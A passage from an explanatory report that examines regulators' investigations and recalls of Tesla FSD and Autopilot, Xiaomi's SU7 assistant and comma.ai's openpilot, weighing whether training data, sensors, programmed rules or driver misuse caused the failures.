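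NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation can open a case if a company has not acted. Its leads include owners' complaints, news reports and formal petitions. In September 2026, for example, a petitioner sent the office three links to videos of Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones. The next month, the office opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The office also gets leads from the reports that companies must file on certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, under a 2021 federal order called the Standing General Order.

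The first full stage is a preliminary evaluation, in which the office gathers incidents and sends the company written questions. If the answers concern the office, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which involves deeper technical testing and comparisons with other makers' cars. NHTSA typically finishes this stage within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. If the agency finds a defect and the company still won't recall the cars, a panel considers whether to force a recall (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*).

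NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed it in July 2026 without a recall, because the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). That decision does not establish whether a learned model or a programmed rule made the cars brake.

The incidents in these files are themselves a skewed sample, because an owner has to notice a problem and take the trouble to complain. People are probably more likely to complain about a system that is often in the news. The counts can therefore show that a type of failure happens, but not how often.

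### The rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla sent its early FSD testers software that let a car drive through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The driver had to enable the function in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be good enough, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

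Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with an update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it.

Tesla programmed its cars to roll through stop signs, with a speed threshold that engineers had chosen and a switch in the settings menu, so a more representative training set would not have changed the behavior. But someone who knew only that the cars were doing this might well have blamed the training data, because people often roll through stop signs and a model trained on their driving could plausibly pick up the habit.

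### The 2023 recall of FSD

A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta, as it then called the feature. The cause is much less clear this time. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes four situations in which the software might break "local traffic laws or customs" before the driver stepped in. It might drive through an intersection when the light had been yellow for some time, or stop too briefly at a stop sign, especially when nobody else was around. It might also adjust its speed badly where the limit changed, or move out of a turn-only lane to go straight on.

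NHTSA had raised these concerns on 25 January 2023. Tesla agreed to a recall two weeks later, although it did not accept the agency's analysis. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. It left the cause as "NR" and described the remedy only as an update that would improve how the car handled these situations, so neither entry shows what was wrong with the software.

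A shortage of examples probably did not cause the failures at yellow lights and stop signs, which a large fleet records constantly. Misuse does not explain much either, since Tesla placed all four situations within the system's operating limits, though the speed problem depended partly on a setting that drivers could adjust. The phrase about local laws and customs suggests another possible cause. If the right action differs from place to place, a model can learn the wrong one for a particular town even from a huge amount of data, as with turning right on red in New York. However, a badly chosen threshold for how long to wait at a stop sign would produce the same behavior, and the filing does not show which was responsible.

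### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, went through a much longer investigation. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case in June 2022. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, again without accepting NHTSA's analysis. It again entered "NR" for the cause.

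A fire engine parked in a highway lane is a rare sight, so the original eleven incidents look like good candidates for a gap in the training data. NHTSA's findings, however, were about the drivers. For NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators went through 956 crashes. They set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was not on. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

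| Type of crash | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or to hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | 31% |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 | 24% |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved apparent misuse that NHTSA considered foreseeable. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, which encouraged confidence, but its checks on drivers were too weak to keep them attentive. Some drivers also used it on slippery roads, against Tesla's recommendations. To keep drivers attentive, Tesla made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and introduced suspensions for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These changes don't improve what the car can recognise, so the recall is not evidence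 of skewed data.

NHTSA's summary does not rule out the training data as a cause. An attentive driver could have avoided the 211 frontal collisions or made them less severe, but the car also failed to avoid them, and the summary does not explain why. Investigators saw the same pattern in every Tesla model and hardware version, so a fault in one generation of cameras or computers is an unlikely explanation. Too few examples of stopped vehicles in the training data would fit the pattern, but so would a rule that made the car slow to brake for stationary objects.

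By the end of July 2025, 98.6% of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened a recall query to check whether the remedy was adequate.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has asked most directly about training data in its investigation of FSD's trouble with poor visibility. The agency opened this preliminary evaluation, which covers about 2.4 million cars, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD drove into conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

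When Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system and focused on it when upgrading its investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

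In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the Standing General Order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the warning system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Even in those three, an earlier warning would not have guaranteed that the driver reacted in time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was concerned that the updated version failed too.

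On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) happens to cover all four of the rival explanations for a failure:

| Explanation | What NHTSA asked for |
|---|---|
| Skewed data | The size of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the warning system, and the number of examples in each that show fog, glare or dust |
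| Sensor limits | The greatest distances at which the sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
| A programmed rule | The cut-off above which the system decides that visibility is bad, and any changes meant to reduce false alarms |
| Human misuse | What drivers understand about the system's limits, and how quickly they react when they have to take over |

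NHTSA's request for counts of training examples is unusual but appropriate. The counts could show that Tesla's training sets contain hardly any examples of glare, or that they contain plenty, which would weaken the data explanation. NHTSA also asked for ten random examples of each condition that triggers a warning, and for counts of correct alerts, false alarms and misses.

### Why the cars missed what was ahead

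In these crashes, the software failed to detect a vehicle ahead and failed to detect that its own view was impaired. The two failures may have different causes.

The limits of cameras most likely explain the missed vehicles. In sun glare or dust, the image may contain no trace of the car ahead, and a model can't learn to detect a car that the image doesn't show. A lack of training examples is a less likely cause, because the missed objects seem to have been ordinary vehicles, which must be very common in Tesla's data. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so it can detect a car through glare.

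Tesla told investors in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon counting", which it said eliminated the degradation caused by glare. If that works on the existing cameras, the sensors were already capturing enough information and the software was losing it, which would count against a hard limit of this kind. NHTSA has asked which hardware can use the technique and whether it would have helped in each crash. The technique would probably help less in dense fog or dust, where little light from the vehicle ahead reaches the camera.

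Tesla's fleet probably encounters a lot of glare, but glare could still be rare in its training data. In a post that NHTSA quoted in its letter, Tesla wrote that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". At that rate, if one mile in a thousand had severe glare or fog, Teslas would drive tens of millions of such miles a year. But a random sample of a million clips would contain only about a thousand from those conditions, and fewer still with a vehicle hidden ahead, so the number in the training data depends on whether Tesla searched for more.

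Tesla might have had difficulty finding clips in which glare hid a vehicle. A collection trigger that requires the cameras to detect a vehicle will not fire when glare hides it. A trigger on hard braking works only if a human sees the danger, and drivers who distrust FSD in low sun will have turned it off already. So the most useful clips may be the hardest to collect, even if cars in the fleet encounter glare every day.

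Skewed data is a more plausible explanation for the missing warnings than for the missed vehicles. Glare is easy to recognise in a picture, even when it hides everything else. A classifier trained on enough varied examples should be able to learn to recognise bad pictures, but one trained mostly on heavy fog might overlook a thin haze of dust. A high cut-off for issuing warnings could also explain why they were missing. If visibility is bad in 1% of driving minutes, and the system detects 95% of those but also raises a false alarm in 2% of the good minutes, then 10,000 minutes would produce 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones. Engineers might reasonably raise the cut-off to spare drivers the false alarms, and the system would then miss more of the real cases. Because bad visibility is rare on the road, they would have this reason to raise it even if the training data were perfect.

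NHTSA asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and what trade-offs it had observed. The agency also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. These changes made the warning less noticeable, and they were design choices unrelated to training data.

Drivers share some of the responsibility, since they have to supervise a Level 2 system and can usually tell when the sun is in their eyes. But they may have misunderstood what FSD could handle. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Elon Musk saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and cites one by Tesla saying that it can drive in a whiteout. In 2025 the agency had already objected to Tesla messages that it thought implied drivers did not need to monitor the system continuously. Drivers' overconfidence in FSD can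 explain why nobody braked, but it does not explain why the software missed the vehicle.

NHTSA picked the nine crashes because visibility was poor, so they can't show that FSD crashes more often in glare than in clear weather. Comparing crash rates would require the number of miles driven in each condition. The agency asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather, so it may not be able to calculate the rates even if it receives full answers.

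Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and false alarms. Tesla still had to answer the request about training examples by 12 August.

### Red lights, wrong-way driving and railway crossings

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 incidents, 44 of them from owners' complaints. The incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Carrier Management (2025) reported that in six of the crashes a Tesla had entered an intersection against a red light. By December the agency had received 62 complaints and identified 14 reports under the Standing General Order and four media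 reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Some involved cars that crossed into opposing lanes or tried to enter roads marked with wrong-way signs. Others involved cars that went straight from turn-only lanes, which is close to one of the manoeuvres Tesla had promised to improve in the 2023 recall.

Red lights are so common that a general shortage of examples is very unlikely to be the problem, although there could still be too little data on unusual junctions, such as those where several signals face the driver at once. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla what the software had perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map and what the car had planned to do. The answers would help narrow down the cause. If the software correctly identified a red light and drove on, the cameras were not at fault, and the error came from a rule or from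 what the model had learned to do at red lights. If it mistook the red light for green or followed another lane's signal, the sensors, the training data and the map would all remain possible causes.

NHTSA also wants to know how far cars drove with FSD, broken down by whether the owner had bought it, subscribed or received a free trial. The agency could then calculate how often incidents occur per mile. The figures could also show whether people on free trials, who are probably newer to the system and may use it on different roads, have incidents more often than paying customers.

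Failures at railway crossings are more likely candidates for a problem caused by skewed data. In September 2025, six Tesla drivers told NBC News about problems with FSD at crossings, and four supplied videos, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). NBC found seven more videos online. NHTSA said it had raised the issue with Tesla, and later that month Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter urging the agency to act. In August 2026, a car running the newest version, 14.3.7, still approached a crossing at 9 mph with the lights flashing and a train coming, and the driver had to brake to stay off the tracks. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reported that it was at least the third such case that year.

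Most drivers who reach a railway crossing find no train and drive over. If a train were coming one time in 200, 99.5% of the recordings would show the driver carrying on. A model trained with every recording weighted equally could do well on average while handling the other 0.5% badly. The other explanations are weaker for the August case. The lights and the train were visible in the dashcam video, which is evidence against a sensor limit, and the driver was paying attention.

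Even so, the evidence is only suggestive. A fleet of this size must pass flashing crossing lights many thousands of times a year, and Tesla could write a trigger to collect that footage. If the training set has too little of it, the fault lies in how Tesla chose its clips. The car also slowed down before it tried to cross, so the software may have detected something and then planned badly. Tesla would do much to settle the question if it published how many clips of active crossings the training set contained and whether adding more reduced the errors.

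Tesla's answers to NHTSA's December letter were originally due on 19 January 2026. On 20 March, NHTSA granted another partial extension (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026), and the case was still at the preliminary stage.

### Late reports and confidential records

All of these investigations depend on NHTSA hearing about crashes. Under the Standing General Order, a company must report some crashes within one day of learning about them and others within five. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla's compliance because many of the company's reports concerned crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that October, lists more than a hundred potentially late reports, including a report on one of the nine crashes in the visibility case.

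The letter contains several possible technical explanations, and NHTSA does not accuse Tesla in it of deliberately holding reports back. Parts in some cars may have failed to transmit data, and NHTSA asked about outages in Tesla's databases. Tesla had also discovered that some of its data sources weren't identifying crashes as intended, and had started working through the older data. In the separate visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine may be too low.

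Late reports may delay improvements as well as investigations. Tesla began work on its visibility update the day after it filed the report of the fatal crash. The report may have prompted the work, and if so, the engineers started seven months later than they could have. Crashes that the system fails to identify would be missing from their analysis.

Outsiders see even less than NHTSA does. In July 2025 Tesla asked the agency to keep a presentation on its glare fix confidential, partly because it included data captured in low visibility (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025)). The following month, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) stated that another of Tesla's answers was entirely confidential. The counts of training examples could easily be kept confidential too.

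The Washington Post sued for access to Tesla's crash records and partly lost. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled Tesla's descriptions of crashes and its hardware and software versions confidential, but was not persuaded that releasing data on operating limits would do harm. Without the descriptions, it is hard to know whether glare or a railway crossing contributed to a crash. Outsiders also need the software versions to check whether an update reduced a particular type of crash, which is one of the better tests of what caused it. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on, and redactions again limit what the public can learn from the records.

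### Xiaomi's recall in China

In September 2025, Xiaomi, a phone maker that began selling cars in 2024, recalled 116,887 of its SU7 electric sedans in China to update their highway assistant, a Level 2 system. China's market regulator said the assistant might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle extreme and unusual situations, which could lead to a collision if the driver did not intervene in time.

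Six months earlier, on the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7 had crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic onto the other side. According to a timeline Xiaomi published soon afterwards, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with the assistant on when the system warned of an obstacle and started to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier at roughly 97 km/h. The impact came two to four seconds after the warning.

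At 116 km/h a car covers about 32 metres a second, so the warning came at most 130 metres before the barrier. A driver who took one second to react and then braked as hard as possible on a dry road would need about 100 metres to stop, so even an attentive driver might have hit the barrier. Xiaomi's timeline also shows that the car had prompted the driver to hold the steering wheel about eight minutes earlier. Inattention may therefore have contributed, but the late warning was a failure of the system.

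Diversions through roadworks are much rarer than ordinary highway driving, and a model trained on few examples of them could well recognise one too late. The sensors are an equally good explanation, because the recall covered the standard SU7, which lacks the lidar (laser scanner) fitted to more expensive versions, and unlit barriers are hard for a camera to make out at night. Neither the regulator's notice nor Xiaomi's timeline gives any information about the training data. The remedy was a software update. If tests showed that updated cars detected such barriers from further away, that would be evidence against a hard sensor limit.

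## Tesla's driving system in Europe and China

A model trained mainly in one region faces a geographic form of distribution shift when it drives in another. FSD's move abroad is a useful test of this shift because a Tesla in Amsterdam has the same kind of cameras and computer as one in California. If FSD drives worse in Amsterdam, the hardware is unlikely to be the reason. Local traffic rules could still be a reason, as could the changes Tesla makes to the software for each market.

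### How far Tesla drove in Europe

North American owners drove about 1.91 billion miles with FSD in Hardware 4 cars between January and October 2025. European customers could not use the system yet, so Tesla staff did the driving there. Tesla's dashboard gives several totals for the staff's mileage. The headline figure is 793,000 miles in eight countries, but the mileages listed for those countries add up to 811,888. The breakdown by road class adds up to 755,922 miles for 2025, and the total for all of Europe is 993,940.

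Tesla does not explain why the totals differ. The number of countries covered can't be the reason, because a total for the whole continent should be larger than one for eight countries. Tesla most likely compiled the figures on different dates while test driving continued. Even the largest is only about 0.05% of the North American total.

All of these miles were driven to test the system. To collect training data, staff drove another 1.95 million miles manually, including about 202,000 in Germany and 38,000 in Finland. European customers also drove 8.9 billion miles manually in 2025, in cars that have cameras. Tesla has not said how much footage from those customers' drives it used for training, so the small number of FSD miles doesn't necessarily mean that it has little European training data.

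Tesla reports that FSD caused no collisions in a million miles of European testing, but that distance is too short to show much about its safety. European customers driving manually would be expected to have about one collision, major or minor, over the same distance on the same classes of road. A system exactly as safe as those customers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no collisions. The result is also compatible with a collision rate nearly three times theirs.

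### How European roads differ

The dashboard compares the two continents by road class. It also counts activations of automatic emergency braking, which are much more common than collisions.

| Road class | Share of manual miles, North America | Share of manual miles, Europe | Braking events per million miles: manual, North America | Manual, Europe | FSD, North America | FSD, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
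| Highway | 45.7% | 44.9% | 119 | 113 | 31 | 8 |
| Arterial | 10.1% | 17.2% | 176 | 304 | 34 | 7 |
| Urban collector | 33.1% | 27.5% | 231 | 454 | 44 | 119 |
| Local access | 11.3% | 10.5% | 344 | 654 | 56 | 683 |

Europeans drive much more on arterials and less on the busier streets within towns than North Americans do. But the road mix differs less between the continents than between FSD and manual driving within North America. About 7% of miles would have to move to another road class to turn the North American manual mix into the European one, compared with 18% to turn it into the FSD mix. Weighting FSD's North American collision rates by the European mix gives 0.245 major collisions per million miles, slightly below the 0.262 for the North American manual mix, so the road mix alone gives no reason to expect problems in Europe.

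This calculation treats a mile of local street in Munich like one in Phoenix, but the braking figures suggest they differ. When people drive Teslas manually away from highways, automatic braking activates 1.7 to 2 times as often in Europe as in North America. Tesla treats these activations as near misses, yet its European customers have 38% to 45% fewer major collisions per mile than its North American ones, depending on the road. The activations therefore can't be an equivalent measure of danger on both continents. Perhaps narrow streets, with cyclists and parked cars close by, trigger the brakes in situations that European drivers handle safely.

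The figure for FSD on European local streets is the most worrying in the table. In North America, FSD had 84% fewer braking events on local streets than manual driving, but in Europe it had slightly more. Its European rate was 12 times its North American rate. The rate for manual driving was only about 1.9 times as high in Europe, which suggests that differences between the streets leave a factor of more than six unexplained.

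A model trained on too few European side streets could produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Tesla had trained its staff to intervene as little as possible, whereas a nervous customer would often brake before the automatic system did. The rate is based on 37 events in 54,000 miles, and Tesla points out that these miles were driven on several software versions. The events also clustered on particular days, so a few difficult places may account for many of them. The system probably did perform worse on these streets, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

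### The tests in six cities

Tesla also tested FSD in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. It chose one fixed route in each city, between 28 and 57 km long, with many difficult features such as multi-lane roundabouts, trams and dense cycle traffic. Trained drivers completed 611 runs with FSD between 1 June and 27 November 2025. Tesla says it did not train the system on any of these routes.

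Each encounter with a feature that Tesla had marked in advance counted as one test. FSD passed if it handled the feature safely and legally without the driver taking over. It failed if the driver had to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. Takeovers elsewhere on the route did not count. These are some of the 24 types of test:

| Test | Number | Failures | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
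| Giving way to trams | 1,181 | 0 | 100% |
| Giving way at bike lanes | 7,108 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Crosswalks | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Intersections | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Highway exits | 861 | 51 | 94.1% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Staying out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 95 | 92.8% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |

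Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. Each run contained about 380 tests, so a 99% pass rate means nearly four failures per run. If every failure was a separate takeover, drivers took over about once every 10 km. The actual rate could be lower, because one takeover at a junction might fail both the intersection test and the traffic-light test. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out takeovers between the marked features.

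A lack of European examples alone doesn't seem to explain the failures. FSD did very well with trams and bike lanes, which are much less common in North America, and badly with stop signs and highway exits, which are common there. However, the tests were not equally demanding, since a car can presumably pass a tram test when no tram is coming but has to stop at every stop sign. Tesla also says it tested FSD on narrow dike roads and busy cycling streets, but gives no separate results for either.

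Some failures were concentrated in particular places. The daytime results come in six groups, apparently one per city. One group contains 58 of the 61 bus-lane failures, and another contains all 26 daytime failures at highway exits. FSD probably failed repeatedly at the same few awkward spots, so the 233,021 tests provide much less independent evidence than they would if each had taken place somewhere different. An average run had 11 roundabout tests, so the six routes probably include only around 60 or 70 different roundabouts.

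Rain made no obvious difference. FSD passed 99.3% of 21,390 tests in rain and 99.0% of the others. It passed 99.1% of 161,104 tests by day and 98.9% of those at other times. At roundabouts, the failure rate rose from 0.9% by day to 1.6% at other times. The mix of cities may differ between these groups, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of light or weather.

Tesla has not published the same test for American cities, so it is impossible to tell whether FSD performs worse in Europe than in the United States or would fail just as often on equally difficult routes in Boston.

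### The Dutch approval

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved version 2026.3.6 of FSD on 10 April 2026, as The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reported. EU rules normally allow hands-free systems only on highways, so Tesla applied under Article 39, a procedure for technology that does not fit the existing rules. It asked for five exemptions, including one that lets the car exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

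RDW checked Tesla's tests and also ran its own. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in extreme weather. The agency compared FSD test cars in Europe with recent Teslas without the feature, and used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with FSD.

RDW also stated in April that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, both the crashes that NHTSA is investigating and FSD's North American safety record are weak evidence about its safety in Europe. That North American record makes up much of the dashboard Tesla prepared for European regulators.

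In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*), and RDW denied that Tesla had misled it. Norway's road authority, which reviewed the Dutch data, supported RDW on one point, telling Reuters that these data were not the ones on Tesla's website (*Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*). It has also told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than the regulators' data do.

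Outsiders can't check RDW's conclusion because RDW, citing Tesla's commercial secrets, has not released its results or said how it measured safety. It has also softened its claim. In April it called FSD safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it called FSD "at least as safe".

By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km without what RDW called "any relevant incidents". European customers driving manually would have had about four major collisions over that distance. If the Dutch cars had no major collisions, that would be good evidence for FSD with an attentive driver. But RDW did not define "relevant", and the term might exclude crashes that RDW blamed on other road users. Tesla now has to report monthly instead of annually. In late November, RDW said it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's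 *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

### Speeding, ice and the EU vote

Other regulators had mixed reactions. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) cites emails in which a Danish official praised FSD's driving in Copenhagen's rush hour. But a Swedish investigator was surprised that Tesla let the system speed. A Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, and Nordic regulators wondered how the cars would handle moose.

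The complaint about speeding mostly concerns a product decision. Teslas in Europe have a "Speed Offset" setting that permits speeds above the legal limit, and a "Contextual Max Speed" that adjusts to the flow of traffic, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*. More European training data would not remove the offset. A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against EU approval unless Tesla disabled speeding, whereas Denmark and Estonia accepted the system, reasoning that drivers remain responsible for their speed.

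Tesla defends the feature by citing 680 higher-speed moments in Europe when FSD exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of them, the car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. But Tesla included only moments with another vehicle nearby, so the sample doesn't cover speeding on empty roads. It also can't be used to estimate how often FSD speeds, because Tesla selected only moments when it did.

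Ice is more likely to be a gap in the data. Finland accounts for only 4% of the mileage Tesla lists for its European FSD testing and 2% of the mileage it lists for manual driving done for training. The city tests ended in November and went no further north than Copenhagen. The training data probably includes some snow, ice and moose, since Tesla has many customers in Canada and the northern United States, but they may still be rare. Tesla's dashboard has no separate results for icy roads.

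Better data would solve only part of this problem, because a driver with both hands off the wheel may have very little time to correct a skid. Finland's transport agency later said FSD often made safer decisions than a human driver, but questioned whether drivers could safely take over after a sudden mistake. The agency was also concerned about steep, winding roads.

Approval for the whole EU requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The responsible committee heard the Dutch case in May 2026 and scheduled further discussions for June and October, but had not voted by late November. By then nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands with national approvals, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve FSD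 in its current form, because of speeding and weak checks on drivers' attention. Germany's transport minister backed EU-wide approval in October.

Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The committee postponed its meeting from December 1 to December 15, and the draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*).

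### Training for China without Chinese recordings

Tesla had a large fleet of customers' cars in China but could not use their recordings in the usual way. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China did not allow Tesla to send training video abroad, and that the US government did not allow it to train its models in China. Tesla instead used publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets to teach its driving system local signs and rules. It also trained the system in simulation, including on bus lanes. Musk called bus lanes one of the biggest challenges in China, because cars may use some of them only at certain hours and drivers get automatic camera fines for using them at the wrong time.

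Internet videos can fill some gaps in coverage, since they show what Chinese signs, junctions and scooters look like. They are much less useful for imitation learning, because a typical online video has only one view and no record of how the driver steered and braked. A clip from a customer's Tesla includes views from several cameras and a record of the driver's actions. A simulator can also supply both, but only for situations that engineers have thought to build.

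Tesla released city-street driving to some Chinese owners in February 2025. Owners soon posted videos of cars entering bus and bicycle lanes, running red lights and going straight from turning lanes, and some reported fines. Most of these errors involve local signs, lane markings and signals, which a system trained without Chinese fleet recordings would be likely to get wrong. The bus-lane errors fit this explanation especially well, because Musk had identified the problem beforehand and FSD's lowest pass rate in the European tests was also for bus lanes.

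Outdated or imprecise maps could have caused some of the same mistakes. In March 2025 Reuters reported that engineers from Baidu, the Chinese internet company, were helping Tesla integrate better map data on lane markings and traffic signals. If better maps alone fixed the lane errors, the training data would be a less likely cause. The red-light errors are harder to attribute because North American drivers reported them too.

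The accounts of errors came from drivers, whose videos, like owners' complaints to NHTSA, can't show how common the errors were. The public measures Chinese authorities took that spring dealt with how carmakers in general test, update and advertise driver assistance. In March Tesla paused a free trial of the feature pending regulatory approval and dropped "FSD" from the feature's Chinese name. Tesla lists China on its dashboard as a country where FSD is available, but gives no mileage or collision figures for Chinese roads.

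## openpilot, a driving model trained on its users' drives

Tesla does not disclose the make-up of its training data, but comma.ai, a much smaller company founded by the hacker George Hotz in 2015, publishes a fair amount about its own. It sells a $999 device that owners mount on their own car's windscreen and plug into the car's control network. The device runs openpilot, open-source Level 2 driver assistance software that works mainly from camera images. In some car models openpilot steers, brakes and accelerates, while in others it only steers and the factory cruise control handles the speed.

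### Who contributes the recordings

comma.ai counts more than 30,000 cars with its devices and about 415 million miles driven. The device works with over 350 models from 27 brands. By default it uploads driving data, which the company uses to train new models.

This fleet has a wider range of vehicles than Tesla's, but its drivers are still self-selected. A Chinese trade article, 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), describes the customers as people who are disappointed with their car's factory system but don't want to replace the car. Many compatible models need electric power steering and adaptive cruise control, so older and cheaper cars probably contribute very little data. People willing to connect a device to their car's steering are presumably also more interested in technology than the average driver.

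In 2025 comma.ai enlarged its list of training clips and published counts for the old and new lists:

| | Old list | New list | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute clips | 437,067 | 2,244,680 | 5.1 times |
| Separate drives | 206,251 | 940,724 | 4.6 times |
| Devices | 11,400 | 15,201 | 1.3 times |
| Car platforms | 210 | 228 | 1.1 times |
| Countries | 71 | 77 | 1.1 times |

The new list is more diverse by every count, as comma.ai said, but most of the growth came from more footage per device, which rose from an average of 38 minutes to 148. Much of that increase may well come from owners who use Firehose Mode, a setting for people who want to upload their driving data, since the new list includes their clips. The number of countries doesn't show how evenly the clips are spread. comma.ai has said that its devices are concentrated in the United States, with smaller clusters in Europe,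 the Middle East and East Asia.

The new list contains about 37,000 hours of driving. At an average of 40 mph, that would be about 1.5 million miles, less than 0.4% of the total the company reports.

comma.ai also releases datasets that anyone can use. One has 3,000 hours of signals from the internal networks of cars in a fleet of 20,000 users, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.10*. Another has about 12,500 hours of steering data. A third, comma2k19, has 33 hours of driving on a California highway, so researchers who train only on that one have a far narrower sample than the company does.

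### How small mistakes compound

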